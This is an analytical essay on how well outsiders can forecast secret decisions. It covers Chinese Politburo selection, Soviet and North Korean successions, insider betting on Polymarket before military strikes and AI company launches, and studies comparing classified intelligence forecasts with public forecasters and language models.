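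Lee interprets his models' misses as a measure of how far Xi has departed from merit. In RSIS's *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-off in Xi Jinping’s Selection of Party Top Brass*, a model he trained on four decades of careers ranked Hu Chunhua first among 19 candidates for the Standing Committee. The four men who rose ranked 7th, 14th, 16th and 17th. Lee and Shih (2024), in *Machine-learning analysis of leadership formation in China*, likewise conclude that most of the new committee would not have risen under conventional standards. By this reasoning, any failed forecast could count as proof that the rules had changed. But the Xi-era model ranked the same nine candidates much better than the older one did, which supports Lee's interpretation. The change may be confined to the top. Lee (2023), in *Machine-learning applications to authoritarian selections*, found that Xi's provincial promotions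 looked much like his predecessors', so models trained on past promotions may still work for provincial posts.

Some outsiders allowed for a break with precedent. *Significance of the 20th NPC*, from the New Delhi research group ORCA, said Xi would probably replace Li Keqiang with an ally and might make an exception for Wang Yi. Asia Society's *China's 20th Party Congress Leadership Reshuffle* (2022), whose subtitle included the question "stasis or sweep", confidently predicted that Xi would stay but was much less certain about who would serve with him. The public evidence probably didn't justify much more confidence than that.

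### Crowds before the congress, and leaks during it

In 2021 Thomas helped set up questions about the congress on the prediction market PredictIt and on Foretell, a crowd-forecasting site run by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. More than a year ahead, both crowds were confident that Xi would stay, at 94% and 87%, and he did. Foretell's forecasters also gave Chen Min'er a 78% chance of a Standing Committee seat, Hu Chunhua 61% and Li Keqiang 50%, but none of the three got one. The forecasters' Brier score on those three questions was 0.82, far worse than the 0.50 they would have scored by saying 50% each time. PredictIt's traders gave Hu an even higher chance, 72%.

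The archived result looks much better, with a final crowd forecast of 3% on the page for RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Hu Chunhua be a member of the Standing Committee* (2021). But the question was about Hu's position on 31 December 2022, so it stayed open for ten weeks after the party had announced the new committee, and by then forecasters only had to read the news to know the answer.

Leaks gave the public better information shortly before China announced its new Politburo Standing Committee in October 2022. According to the state news agency Xinhua, the Politburo approved the list of candidates for the Central Committee on 29 September. SinoInsider's *More on Hu Jintao’s closing ceremony early exit* (2022) estimates that the leaders had settled the top posts by mid-October at the latest, and reports that lists of the Standing Committee were then circulating on Chinese social media.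 On 17 October, six days before the announcement, the Wall Street Journal cited people close to party leaders and got six of the seven names right. During the congress, South China Morning Post's *Bigger-than-expected changes loom as Xi Jinping shapes China’s top leadership* reported that as many as four seats could change, and four did.

A correct forecast from mid-October is weak evidence of skill, as it was after the *Dobbs* leak. Some of the lists were wrong, though, and a reader without contacts in Beijing had no reliable way to pick the right one. In 2017, two of the most popular rumours, that Li Keqiang would lose his seat and that Wang Qishan would keep his, were wrong.

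### Reading the signs

Outsiders without inside sources study what the regime shows in public. During the Cold War this practice was called Kremlinology. Kremlinologists tracked the order in which newspapers listed Soviet leaders, who stood near whom at parades, who was missing, and small changes in official wording. This approach is sensible because in a state that controls its press, someone has usually approved the order of a list of names, and lower-ranking officials use it to learn whom to obey.

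The method has had successes. In June 1953 Soviet newspapers named the leaders who had attended an opera at the Bolshoi Theatre and left out Lavrenty Beria, the head of the security police. His colleagues had arrested him the day before the performance but didn't announce it for another two weeks.

Analysts of China now supplement their reading of official media with counts and machine analysis. MacroPolo tracked each Standing Committee member's share of mentions on the main state television news. Thomas used prominence in newspapers, along with a 2021 party resolution that placed Xi's leadership at the centre of the party's history, to argue that Xi faced little meaningful opposition. *The "Value" of Propaganda* describes analysing official texts by machine, on the assumption that propaganda often changes before policy does.

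Thomas judged Xi's strength correctly but couldn't tell from it what Xi would do with it. A leader who can promote anyone may keep the age rule or break it, and the People's Daily would probably cover him the same way in either case.

Absences mislead more often, because people also vanish when they are ill or on holiday. Xi disappeared for two weeks in September 2012, shortly before he took power. He was out of sight again in September 2022, when rumours of a coup spread on Twitter. In April 2020 the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, missed a major anniversary and stayed out of view for about three weeks. A defector who had just won a seat in South Korea's parliament said he was 99% certain that Kim had died, but Kim then reappeared at the opening of a fertiliser factory.

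Outsiders can disagree about why something happened even when they have it on video. At the close of the 2022 congress, attendants led the former leader Hu Jintao out of the hall on camera. Many observers thought that Hu had just discovered Xi's real list of leaders and that Xi had him removed. SinoInsider considered illness more likely, partly because the names had been leaking for days and Hu would almost certainly have known them.

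### Who comes next

When a leader has died, outsiders have usually had the successor on their shortlist. In the last years of Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union from 1964 to 1982, Western analysts saw Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko as the main contenders. Andropov succeeded Brezhnev, and when Andropov died in 1984, Chernenko succeeded him. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took over in March 1985, had been widely seen as a front-runner for months.

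In each of these three successions, the new leader first headed the committee that organised his predecessor's funeral. This was a reliable sign of who would rule in that period, but it gave at most a few days' notice, and it had failed before. Felix Dzerzhinsky organised Lenin's funeral and never led the country. Nikita Khrushchev organised Stalin's in 1953 but took several years to defeat his rivals.

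The deaths themselves were harder to detect. In February 1984 Dusko Doder, the Washington Post's Moscow correspondent, correctly inferred from solemn music on the radio and lights burning late in government buildings that Andropov had probably died. American officials doubted it, and his newspaper moved the story to an inside page.

In North Korea, too, outsiders eventually identified the heir but did not know when he would take over. For years many expected Kim Jong Il to hand power to his eldest son, Kim Jong Nam, who lost favour after Japanese officials caught him entering Japan on a false passport in 2001. In 2003 a Japanese chef who had worked for the family wrote that Kim Jong Il preferred his youngest son, Kim Jong Un. South Korean intelligence reached the same conclusion in 2009, and in September 2010 the regime made Kim Jong Un a general and gave him a senior party post. When Kim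 Jong Il died on 17 December 2011, outsiders had little doubt about who would succeed him. Yet South Korea and the United States seem to have learned of his death two days later, from North Korean television.

In Iran the information was more contradictory. Outsiders had long considered Mojtaba Khamenei, the second son of the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, a leading candidate to succeed him. The other leading candidate was the president, Ebrahim Raisi, until he died in a helicopter crash in 2024. Many experts thought the regime would not let a son succeed his father, because it had come to power by overthrowing a monarchy. In June 2025, during Iran's war with Israel, the New York Times reported that Khamenei had named three clerics as possible successors, not including Mojtaba. Reuters reported the same month that Mojtaba was one of two front-runners. American and Israeli strikes killed Ali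 Khamenei on 28 February 2026, and in March the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who appoint the supreme leader, chose Mojtaba.

A forecaster who trusted either the norm against inheritance or the first of those two reports would have lowered their estimate of the eventual winner's chances. That report may have been accurate when it appeared, though, because the war changed the situation the clerics faced when they chose.

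An heir can also lose his position. Mao Zedong turned against two successive heirs, Liu Shaoqi and Lin Biao. Iran's first supreme leader, Ruhollah Khomeini, dismissed his designated successor, Hossein Ali Montazeri, a few months before his own death in 1989. A forecast that names the current heir is therefore much more likely to be right when the leader is already dying than when he may rule for another decade.

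### When leaders and generals fall

In October 1964, Khrushchev's colleagues called him back to Moscow from a holiday by the Black Sea and removed him from power. This surprised Western governments, and Khrushchev himself did not see it coming in time to stop it. The choice of Brezhnev to replace him was less surprising, because many outsiders already regarded Brezhnev as a likely heir.

Insiders remove most authoritarian leaders who fall. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and coups removed about two thirds of them. Plotters have to hide their plans from a ruler who controls the police, so foreign analysts usually can't see them either. A credible public warning would also tend to prevent the coup it predicted, because the ruler could act on it.

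Researchers have had more success identifying countries at risk. In 2010 Jack Goldstone and colleagues published a model that distinguished countries heading for serious instability, such as civil war, from stable ones with more than 80% accuracy two years ahead. Because such crises are rare, most of the model's warnings could still be wrong. If three of 160 countries were heading for a crisis and the model classified 80% of each group correctly, it would flag two or three of them along with about 31 stable countries. Only about one warning in fourteen would be right. Predicting that a particular leader will fall in a particular month is even harder.

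China's recent purges have been almost as difficult to foresee. In January 2022 Thomas noted that purges of senior officials and officers had fallen by more than two thirds since 2015, which suggested that Xi felt secure, but they then increased again. In October 2022 Xi appointed six officers to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. By January 2026 five of them had lost their posts or come under investigation. The last two were Liu Zhenli and Zhang Youxia, the general Xi had kept on at 72. According to the background notes to a prediction-market question, *Will Xi Jinping purge Li Qiang in 2026*, the Politburo member Ma Xingrui came under investigation in April 2026, and the campaign has removed more than 100 senior officers since 2022.

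Closeness to Xi had been the best guide to who would rise in 2022, but it did not protect people afterwards. Miao Hua, one of the five, had worked with Xi in Fujian province, and Lee's model had predicted his promotion to the Politburo partly for that reason. A model based on the 2022 promotions would have rated several of these men as safe.

Absences have given some warning of these purges. The foreign minister Qin Gang vanished a month before he lost his job in July 2023, and the defence minister Li Shangfu about two months before he lost his that October. General He Weidong was missing for about seven months before the party announced his expulsion in October 2025. In such cases outsiders were detecting a decision that Xi had probably already made, and they had much less evidence before the men disappeared.

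## Do betting markets predict secret decisions or leak them?

Someone who knows a secret decision can leak it to a newspaper, as happened during China's 2022 party congress, or bet on it. Such betting is called informed trading, and it can make a market's price more accurate even when no outsider has predicted the decision. Betting on the 2025 conclave and the Supreme Court's tariff ruling showed no sign of informed trading, but betting before several military strikes did, as did some betting on AI companies.

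A committee of five chooses the Nobel Peace Prize winner in private. In 2025, Polymarket prices were a poor forecast of its choice until the hours before the announcement on 10 October, when the price for the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado rose from about 4% to about 70%. She won. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) notes that Nobel officials investigated the bets.

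### How one trader moves a price

Suppose a contract on whether a company will release a product this week trades at 10 cents. Other traders are offering 10,000 Yes contracts at 10 cents, 10,000 at 15 cents, 10,000 at 25 cents and more at 40 cents. An employee who knows the release is set for Thursday buys the 30,000 cheapest contracts for $5,000, and will collect $30,000 if the release goes ahead. The cheapest contract left costs 40 cents, so one buyer has moved the price from 10 to 40 cents in seconds.

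The price then depends on how other traders react. Those who still think the chance is 10% will sell at 40 cents and push the price back down, while those who suspect the buyer knows something will buy too. An employee with only $5,000 can't raise the price to 95 cents alone, so the price may reflect only part of what the insider knows.

Polymarket publishes every trade under a pseudonymous wallet address, which lets outsiders check how old an account is, what it has bet on before and how much it staked. Professional traders usually buy slowly to avoid driving up the price, so a sudden jump suggests a buyer in a hurry.

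If large purchases by new accounts were five times as common before events that happen as before events that don't, seeing one should raise a 10% forecast to about 36%. However, outsiders don't know the true ratio, and a reckless gambler can make the same kind of purchase as an insider. Some traders also run bots that copy suspected insiders, so ten purchases may all stem from one person's information or hunch.

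### Why the information arrives late

Months before an announcement, there is often nothing to leak because nobody has decided yet. Early inside information can also turn out to be wrong. Prosecutors say a Google engineer bet in October 2025 that Kendrick Lamar would be Google's most-searched person of the year, when internal data had him on course to win (Reuters, *US charges Google engineer with insider trading on Polymarket*, 2026). Another musician, D4vd, came first.

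Waiting also suits an insider with little competition, because it ties up less money and gives other traders less time to notice. The best returns come from contracts on exact dates, which reward only someone who knows the timetable. In a sample of markets on Israeli attacks on Yemen, a winning $1,000 bet at the average price made $9,000 if the contract named a single day, and $1,325 if it covered more than a week. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) reports that 87.5% of documented insider cases involved contracts on whether something would happen by a given date.

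### Bets on AI companies

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. The Information, a technology news site, reported that in the week before the release, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that the company would release a new model by 13 December, and that four of them together made over $13,000. It found the trades on the accounts' public pages. The trades are weak evidence of a leak, because the press had already reported that GPT-5.2 was imminent and an attentive outsider could have made the same bet.

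The betting before OpenAI launched its web browser that October is harder to explain. In the 40 hours before the launch, 13 wallets that had never traded before staked $309,486 on the right outcome, according to the data company Unusual Whales in a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider bets on OpenAI events since March 2023, based on factors including account age, trading history and stake size. In November 2023, two days after the board dismissed Sam Altman, one new wallet bet that he would return as chief executive. It made over $16,000 and never bet again.

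Outsiders can't tell how many of the 77 positions came from insiders. The 13 browser wallets may belong to one person, or to friends who shared a tip, so they don't count as 13 independent correct guesses. The bet on Altman could have been good judgement, because newspapers were already reporting that investors wanted him back. The most useful missing figure is how many new wallets made similar bets on OpenAI and lost. If 100 strangers each open an account and buy a fairly priced 20-cent contract, about 20 will win and have perfect records.

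OpenAI has confirmed one case, telling staff early in 2026 that it had dismissed an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets. It has not revealed the employee's name or trades, so it is unclear whether the bets are among the 77.

The largest sums involve Google. *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* (Dubach, 2026) describes how an account called AlphaRaccoon bet on 23 outcomes of the company's annual list of top searches in December 2025 and got 22 right. If each bet had been an independent coin flip, the chance of doing that well would have been about one in 350,000. In May 2026 prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with fraud and money laundering. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* alleges that he ran the account and used confidential information to make more than $1.2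 million. Google put him on leave and said it had cooperated with the investigation, according to OPB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026).

Dubach reports that the account in the search list case had also bet on an AI decision, making over $150,000 in November 2025 by correctly predicting the launch window of Google's AI model Gemini 3.0.

### Bets before military action

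On Saturday 21 June 2025 the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. This case is unusually informative because Polymarket had separate contracts on whether a strike would happen by each of several days. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a non-profit research group, looked for "longshot" bets, meaning at least $2,500 staked by one wallet within an hour at 35 cents or less. It found one such bet on the contracts for Thursday and Friday, which passed without a strike, and 19 on the contracts for Saturday, Sunday and Monday, most of them placed in the hours before the strike. Eight wallets made $1.8 million between them.

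Some of those bettors may have been outsiders. Flight trackers had spotted American bombers heading west over the Pacific that day, and people who bet on a strike because of that sighting would have won, even though the bombers were decoys.

Israel brought the first known criminal case. In February 2026 it announced charges against a civilian and an army reservist for allegedly using classified information to bet on operations during the June 2025 war with Iran. A linked account had won all seven of its bets and made about $150,000.

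The first American case followed in April. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information* alleges that Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a special forces soldier, made more than $400,000 betting on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. According to Bloomberg Law's *Soldier Charged With Using Classified Data to Bet on Maduro* (2026), prosecutors say he helped plan and carry out the raid and opened his account around 26 December, about a week before the raid.

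On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli forces attacked Iran. Six new wallets made about $1.2 million on a contract on whether the United States would strike by that date (Mitts and Ofir, *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, 2026). One of them placed its first bet 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance. Overton and Pan found that large sums flowed into such bets between 05:00 and 06:00 UTC, shortly before the strikes began at 06:15 (*Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?*, 2026). An outsider who checked the price two hours before the strikes would have learned very little about whether they were coming.

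In August 2026, news outlets reported that prediction markets were revealing military secrets. They drew on the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*, which identified 152 wallets in military markets as the most likely insiders. The 152 are "orcas", its term for wallets that bet on only one or two types of market and win at least 75% of their longshots. More than half of all orcas placed their first longshot within two days of opening an account. The 152 bet $2 million on military longshots and won 97.2% of the time, according to Task & Purpose, a military news site.

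Large traders and bots then seem to copy them. Landymore (2026) reports in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* that two followers staked $200,000 and $100,000 after an orca had bet on American action against Iran.

### How many of the winners were insiders?

Researchers have screened Polymarket's records in several ways, and their counts differ enormously because they count different things.

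| Screen | What it flags | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mitts and Ofir | One wallet's bets on one market, if their size, profit, timing and one-sidedness look suspicious | 210,718 |
| Gómez-Cram and colleagues | Accounts that may be trading on private information | 1,950 |
| Anti-Corruption Data Collective | Specialised wallets that win at least 75% of their longshots | 556, including the 152 in military markets |
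| Unusual Whales | Suspicious positions on OpenAI events | 77 |

Mitts and Ofir found that the bets they flagged won 69.9% of the time, far more than chance would produce, and estimated the abnormal profits at $143 million over two years. But profit was one of their criteria for flagging bets, so the high win rate partly reflects how they chose them. The orcas' 97.2% win rate has the same problem, since a wallet had to win at least 75% of its longshots to qualify. The $143 million also averages only about $680 for each flagged combination of wallet and market, which suggests that many of the flagged bettors were not insiders with a valuable secret. Mitts and Ofir call their total a lower bound because the screen misses small and disguised bets, but they acknowledge that some of the patterns could be coincidence.

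Comparing types of market gives more convincing evidence. In markets on elections and approval ratings, where inside information is scarce, 11% of the wallets that bet on longshots won at least 90% of those bets. In markets on decisions by governments, armies and other institutions, 18% did. If luck and skill alone would give 11% of wallets such records in both types of market, they would explain about three fifths of the near-perfect records in the institutional markets. This is a rough estimate, since the two groups of bettors may differ in other ways.

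Military markets stand out much more. Longshots there won 52% of the time, although their prices implied at most a 35% chance, compared with a win rate of about 24% for longshots in election markets. However, many of the military bets were on the same few strikes, so they provide far fewer independent tests than there were bets. A run of surprising attacks would also produce some of this excess without any leaks.

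Skilled outsiders seem to be mainly responsible for setting prices. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* cites the finding by Gómez-Cram and colleagues that 3.14% of Polymarket's 1.72 million accounts, or about 54,000, produce most of the movement of prices towards the right answer. Even if all 1,950 suspected insiders were in that group, they would make up under 4% of it.

Detection is also much easier in hindsight. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026) examined 18 markets on the 2026 conflict with Iran, but only one met all the requirements of its method for measuring how much information had leaked into prices. Even a convincing pattern doesn't identify the bettor. The head of the blockchain analysis firm Bubblemaps told ForkLog that he had no evidence that the suspected insiders his firm had found were military,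 or even American.

### Is informed trading good for forecasts?

The argument for insider betting is that anyone who wants to know what will happen should let the people who will make it happen bet on it. The gambling-law professor Rose (2026) makes this point in *Did Insiders Bet on War with Iran?*, but he also calls the practice ethically repulsive. The columnist Matt Levine, whom Dubach cites, sees the wrong as a kind of theft, because the information belongs to the trader's employer, client or country.

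Better forecasts of military operations largely benefit the wrong people. An hour's warning of an air strike is of little use to most of the public, but could be very useful to the country about to be bombed. Nobody has shown publicly that an enemy has acted on such a signal. A price of 17% is a weak warning, though a cluster of new wallets all buying at once is a clearer one.

Informed trading could also make prices less accurate in the long run by driving honest traders away. Suppose a trader sells Yes contracts at 12 cents on an event with a 10% chance. The seller gains an average of 2 cents on each contract sold to an ordinary buyer and loses 88 cents on each one sold to an insider who knows the event will happen. If insiders buy more than about one contract in 45, the seller loses money on average. To break even when insiders buy one in ten, the seller would have to charge 19 cents,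 which ordinary buyers have good reason to refuse.

So far there is little sign that traders are leaving. Polymarket's daily active users more than tripled in a year, to over 150,000, as the scandals accumulated. Trading in the military markets was also rising in early 2026, so the overall growth does not seem to mask a decline there. On current evidence, the danger to operations seems to me a stronger objection than the danger to liquidity.

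### What the rules forbid

American law allows some betting on inside knowledge. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates exchanges such as Kalshi, relies mainly on an anti-fraud rule. Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* that a trade is generally illegal only if the trader deceptively obtained or used confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. A farmer may trade grain futures on private knowledge of the harvest. An employee breaches a duty by betting on the company's secret launch date, but a stranger who overhears the date in a restaurant generally does not.

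The CFTC issued an advisory on 25 February 2026, three days before the attack on Iran. According to Gibson Dunn's *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users* (2026), the agency warned that traders may break the law if they use confidential information in breach of a duty, such as one to an employer, or if they bet on an event they can influence.

The case against Van Dyke was the agency's first insider-trading complaint over event contracts (Axios, *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid*, 2026). It filed a civil case against Spagnuolo in May. By then Kalshi had flagged more than 400 suspicious trades since January, over twice as many as in all of 2025 (Reuters, *Prediction markets see surge in suspicious trades as popularity explodes*, 2026). News emerged in August that Polymarket had referred dozens of its own traders to the Justice Department (Tupikova, *Polymarket Referred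 Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*, 2026).

Enforcement will probably deter some employees of AI companies, who have well-paid jobs to lose. It is less likely to deter people prosecutors can't identify. Kalshi requires government identification, but Polymarket's international platform does not, and one person can run many wallets there.

### Reading a record that includes leaks

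A market's score depends heavily on when the price is taken. At 17%, the Iran contract would have had a Brier score of 1.38, far worse than the 0.50 for a coin flip. A price of 95% just before the news would have scored 0.005. Scoring only final prices would therefore make the market look excellent at predicting wars.

Researchers should score market prices at fixed times before the announcement, such as a month, a week and a day, and compare them with the base rate. If nearly all of the improvement over the base rate comes in the last few hours, and no public news explains it, the record mostly measures how well the institution keeps secrets. It is weak evidence of how well the market would forecast a decision that nobody has made yet. Even a price from a week before the announcement may reflect a leak if insiders had already decided by then, so researchers should also take into account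 when the decision was made.

A price that reflects a leak is still useful to someone who just wants to know what is about to happen, like an anonymous tip in a newspaper. A price that doesn't move is much less informative. Suppose an event has a 20% chance, and insiders visibly move the price before one in four such events and never move it otherwise. If the price stays still, the chance falls only to about 16%.

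## What separates the decisions outsiders can forecast from those they cannot?

Even where nothing leaks, outsiders predict the decisions of some closed institutions far better than those of others. The table compares the four institutions with the most extensive forecasting records. The last two rows give the best scored result for each institution and a simple baseline for the same test.

| | US Supreme Court | Federal Reserve | Papal conclave | Chinese party leadership |
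|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often it decides | 50 to 90 argued cases a term | Normally eight meetings a year | Every decade or two | Every five years |
| Open outcomes | 2 | 2 or 3 | 133 electors in 2025 | 126 ways to fill four seats from nine candidates in 2022 |
| Past votes public? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Wants outsiders to predict it? | No | Usually | No | No |
| Stability of norms | High | Fairly high, but priorities shift | Stable rules, mostly new electors | Low since 2022 |
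| Best scored record | 82% of 56 cases, at the end of oral argument | 28 of 28 meetings, a day ahead | Final favourite won 3 of 11 | Top four picks included three of the four newcomers, four months ahead |
| Simple baseline | 73% (always "reverse") | 61% (repeat the last decision) | 0.75% (random elector in 2025) | 1.8 newcomers on average (four random names) |

### Which features seem to matter

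Outsiders are right most often about the Fed and least often about conclaves, but the ranking changes if we measure how much they improve on a simple baseline. Betting favourites have won 27% of the recorded conclaves, while a cardinal picked at random would have won perhaps 1% or 2%. So bettors know a lot about conclaves but are still usually wrong, because there are so many possible winners. At the Supreme Court, forecasters are usually right but barely beat the rule of always predicting that the Court will reverse the lower court.

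The number of possible outcomes may not fully explain which decisions outsiders can forecast. In 2022 the Chinese Communist Party could fill its four open seats in about as many ways as the conclave had electors, yet one model's top four names included three of the four winners. This is weak evidence, since four names picked at random would include at least three winners one time in six.

The Court and the Fed also decide often and publish their votes, so outsiders can learn how they respond to circumstances and quickly find out when a forecast is wrong. Stable norms matter too, because past votes are useful only while the institution keeps behaving the same way.

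The Fed is the only one of the four that usually wants outsiders to predict it. The forecasters' record of 28 out of 28 on the Fed overstates how much this helps, because they forecast its decisions a day ahead, whereas the Court forecasts came weeks or months ahead. Karvetski, in *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, scored daily forecasts for 25 meetings of the Fed and the central banks of the euro area, Britain and Japan, with about 70 days of forecasts per meeting. Polymarket's average Brier score was 0.126. If Karvetski used Brier's original scale, that is equivalent to always giving the right outcome about 75% and a single alternative the rest. Superforecasters did slightly better, at 0.102, though Karvetski works for Good Judgment, which sells their forecasts. The best language model's forecasts of Supreme Court cases scored roughly 0.32 on Brier's original scale. Central banks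 therefore still look easier to forecast than the Court at longer horizons, but much less predictable than the day-ahead record suggests.

Four institutions are too few to prove what causes the difference. The two that decide often are also the two that publish votes and choose between few outcomes, so any of these features could be responsible. The cause could also be something missing from the table, such as the economic data and legal briefs that outsiders can read before a decision.

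Changes within a single institution are stronger evidence, because more of the other conditions stay the same. After the Fed began announcing its decisions, the average surprise fell from half the size of a rate change to a quarter. A model trained on Chinese promotions from before Xi was far worse at predicting those of 2022 than one trained on promotions from his era. A language model's accuracy on Supreme Court cases rose from 71% to 82% when it was given the oral argument. None of these comparisons fully isolates one cause. The Fed, for example, also started making most of its rate changes at scheduled meetings.

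In all three cases, outsiders did better when they had more relevant evidence of how the current decision-makers choose. Secret deliberations seem to be less of an obstacle, since the justices and the Fed's committee also deliberate in private.

### The same questions, with and without secrets

The most direct way to measure how much secrecy hinders outsiders' forecasts is to ask people with and without secret information the same questions. American intelligence agencies made this possible in 2010 by launching a prediction market on their classified network. People with access traded for points instead of money, and about 4,300 of them made an estimated 190,000 forecasts (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022, *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*).

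The agencies' research funding body, IARPA, also ran a forecasting tournament for teams of academics. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won using volunteers who had no access to classified information. In a 2015 study, Seth Goldstein of IARPA and colleagues compared the project with the classified market on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The project's best method was more accurate, with an average Brier score of about 0.15, against 0.23 for the market. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, put the advantage at 34.7%.

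The study did not test whether superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%, though people often cite this result as proof that they did. Its winning method pooled a few dozen superforecasters with thousands of ordinary volunteers, and no group in the study was made up only of superforecasters. The 30% figure appeared earlier, in The Washington Post's *More Chatter Than Needed*, a November 2013 column that relied on an unnamed participant in the project. Fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed by then.

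A more serious objection is that the two sides combined their forecasts differently. The classified market used its price as the forecast. The project's algorithm averaged recent forecasts from selected volunteers, giving more weight to volunteers with a good record, relevant expertise and a promising psychological profile. It then pushed the average towards 0% or 100%, which can help because an average is often too cautious. If ten people each say 70% for different reasons, their combined evidence may justify a much higher figure.

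The research consultancy Arb concluded in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022) that the algorithm used to combine the volunteers' forecasts accounted for part of their advantage over the classified prediction market. A plain average of their forecasts did notably worse than the classified market, and an ordinary prediction market the project ran for them did about as well as the classified one. The researchers picked the winning algorithm after seeing the results, although several others came within 2% of it.

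AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a project member as saying that the project beat the classified market by 25% or 30%, which was about the margin by which superforecasters were beating the project's own market.

The comparison between the two markets is the most useful one here because their methods were roughly the same. It suggests that classified access helped little on these questions. However, the two groups of forecasters also differed in ways that could hide some benefit of classified information: the volunteers may have been more skilled, and some analysts may have been forecasting outside their own field. The type of crowd can matter more than the method. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) found that prediction markets and team-based polls were statistically tied, while small groups of elite forecasters beat larger crowds.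 Nobody can rerun the comparison on the same classified market, because its funding ended in 2020.

### What a secret report adds

In another study, *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) took 99 questions from 41 restricted intelligence reports, such as whether two armed groups would clash by a certain date. Five experienced analysts who had not written the reports gave their own probabilities before and after reading them, though not every analyst answered every question.

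The new forecast was more accurate than the old one in 113 instances and less accurate in 91. That difference could easily be luck, but the count ignores the size of the changes. Mandel (2019) calculated in a reanalysis, *Too soon to tell*, that the readers' average Brier score improved from 0.194 to 0.150, on the scale where always saying 50% scores 0.25. The classified market scored 0.188 on the same questions. One secret report may therefore have helped somewhat, even though the readers already had access to other classified information.

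The benefit did not come mainly from adopting the reports' conclusions. Readers became more accurate in 72 of the 153 instances (47%) when they moved their forecasts in the direction they thought the report implied, compared with 32 of the 37 (86%) when they moved the opposite way. The reports' evidence and explanations may have been more useful than their predictions, though 37 instances from five people is a small sample.

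All of these scores are less impressive given that, as the study's calibration figures imply, only 18 of the 99 events happened. Forecasting a 0% chance every time would have scored about 0.18, slightly better than the classified market. Forecasting 18% every time would have scored 0.15, matching the analysts after they had read the reports, although nobody knew that rate in advance. The comparison is rough because Mandel's averages count a question once for each reader.

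### Experts and simple baselines

Tetlock had found something similar in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which scored political experts' forecasts. The experts beat undergraduates but did much worse than the better statistical models, and more experience did not make them more accurate. According to Slate Star Codex's summary, "hedgehogs", who interpret events through one big idea, did worse than random guessing, while "foxes", who adapt their approach to each problem, did a little better than random.

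These results do not mean that expertise is always useless. Tetlock notes in *Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014) that the experts did worst when they forecast far ahead, often five years or more, and when they held strong theories and did not feel accountable for their predictions. But if years of studying a country add so little to a five-year forecast, a few secret documents may not add much either.

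Canadian intelligence analysts have a much better record. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave their forecasts numerical probabilities in internal versions of their reports, and experts from outside their division later judged what had happened.

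The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their average Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for always forecasting the overall frequency of the events, which gives a skill score of 0.69. They explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Tetlock's book. The study left out forecasts that were too vague to judge, but including them and counting their outcomes as partly or half right only worsened the Brier score to 0.090.

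The analysts were also too cautious. Mandel and Barnes corrected each probability f with the formula

f^a ÷ (f^a + (1 − f)^a)

where values of a above 1 push forecasts away from 50%. The best value was 2.2, which turns 70% into 87%. The correction reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. The true benefit is probably smaller, since they chose a using the same forecasts. Still, it shows that analysts can have good information and state their conclusions too timidly. In a 2017 follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes again found good calibration and underconfidence, this time in 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely".

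It is hard to tell how much secret information helped the Canadian analysts, because nobody without access to it answered the same questions. Tetlock and Mellers point out that 96% of the forecasts covered less than a year and that more than half earned a nearly perfect score. In one example, the analysts gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. A careful newspaper reader might well have given the same estimate. Tetlock and Mellers also report that their best tournament teams, without classified access, achieved similar Brier scores over similar periods, though on different questions.

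### How far public information goes

Language models can search far more public information than any analyst can read, so their forecasts help show how accurate outsiders can be when using it. In mid-2025, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* found that models still fell short of top human forecasters. A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that models had probably caught up, though Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reasonably objects that this compares improving models with human forecasts from 2024.

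About half of the questions in that comparison come from prediction markets and other forecasting sites, and forecasters could see each question's current price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested whether 527 sets of forecasts improved on that price. None demonstrably did, after correction for the number of tests. The two strongest, an AI system called Cassi and the superforecasters' median, beat the market's Brier score by 0.022 and 0.017. Dominus also describes a Financial Times test on Federal Reserve decisions, in which AI matched the market.

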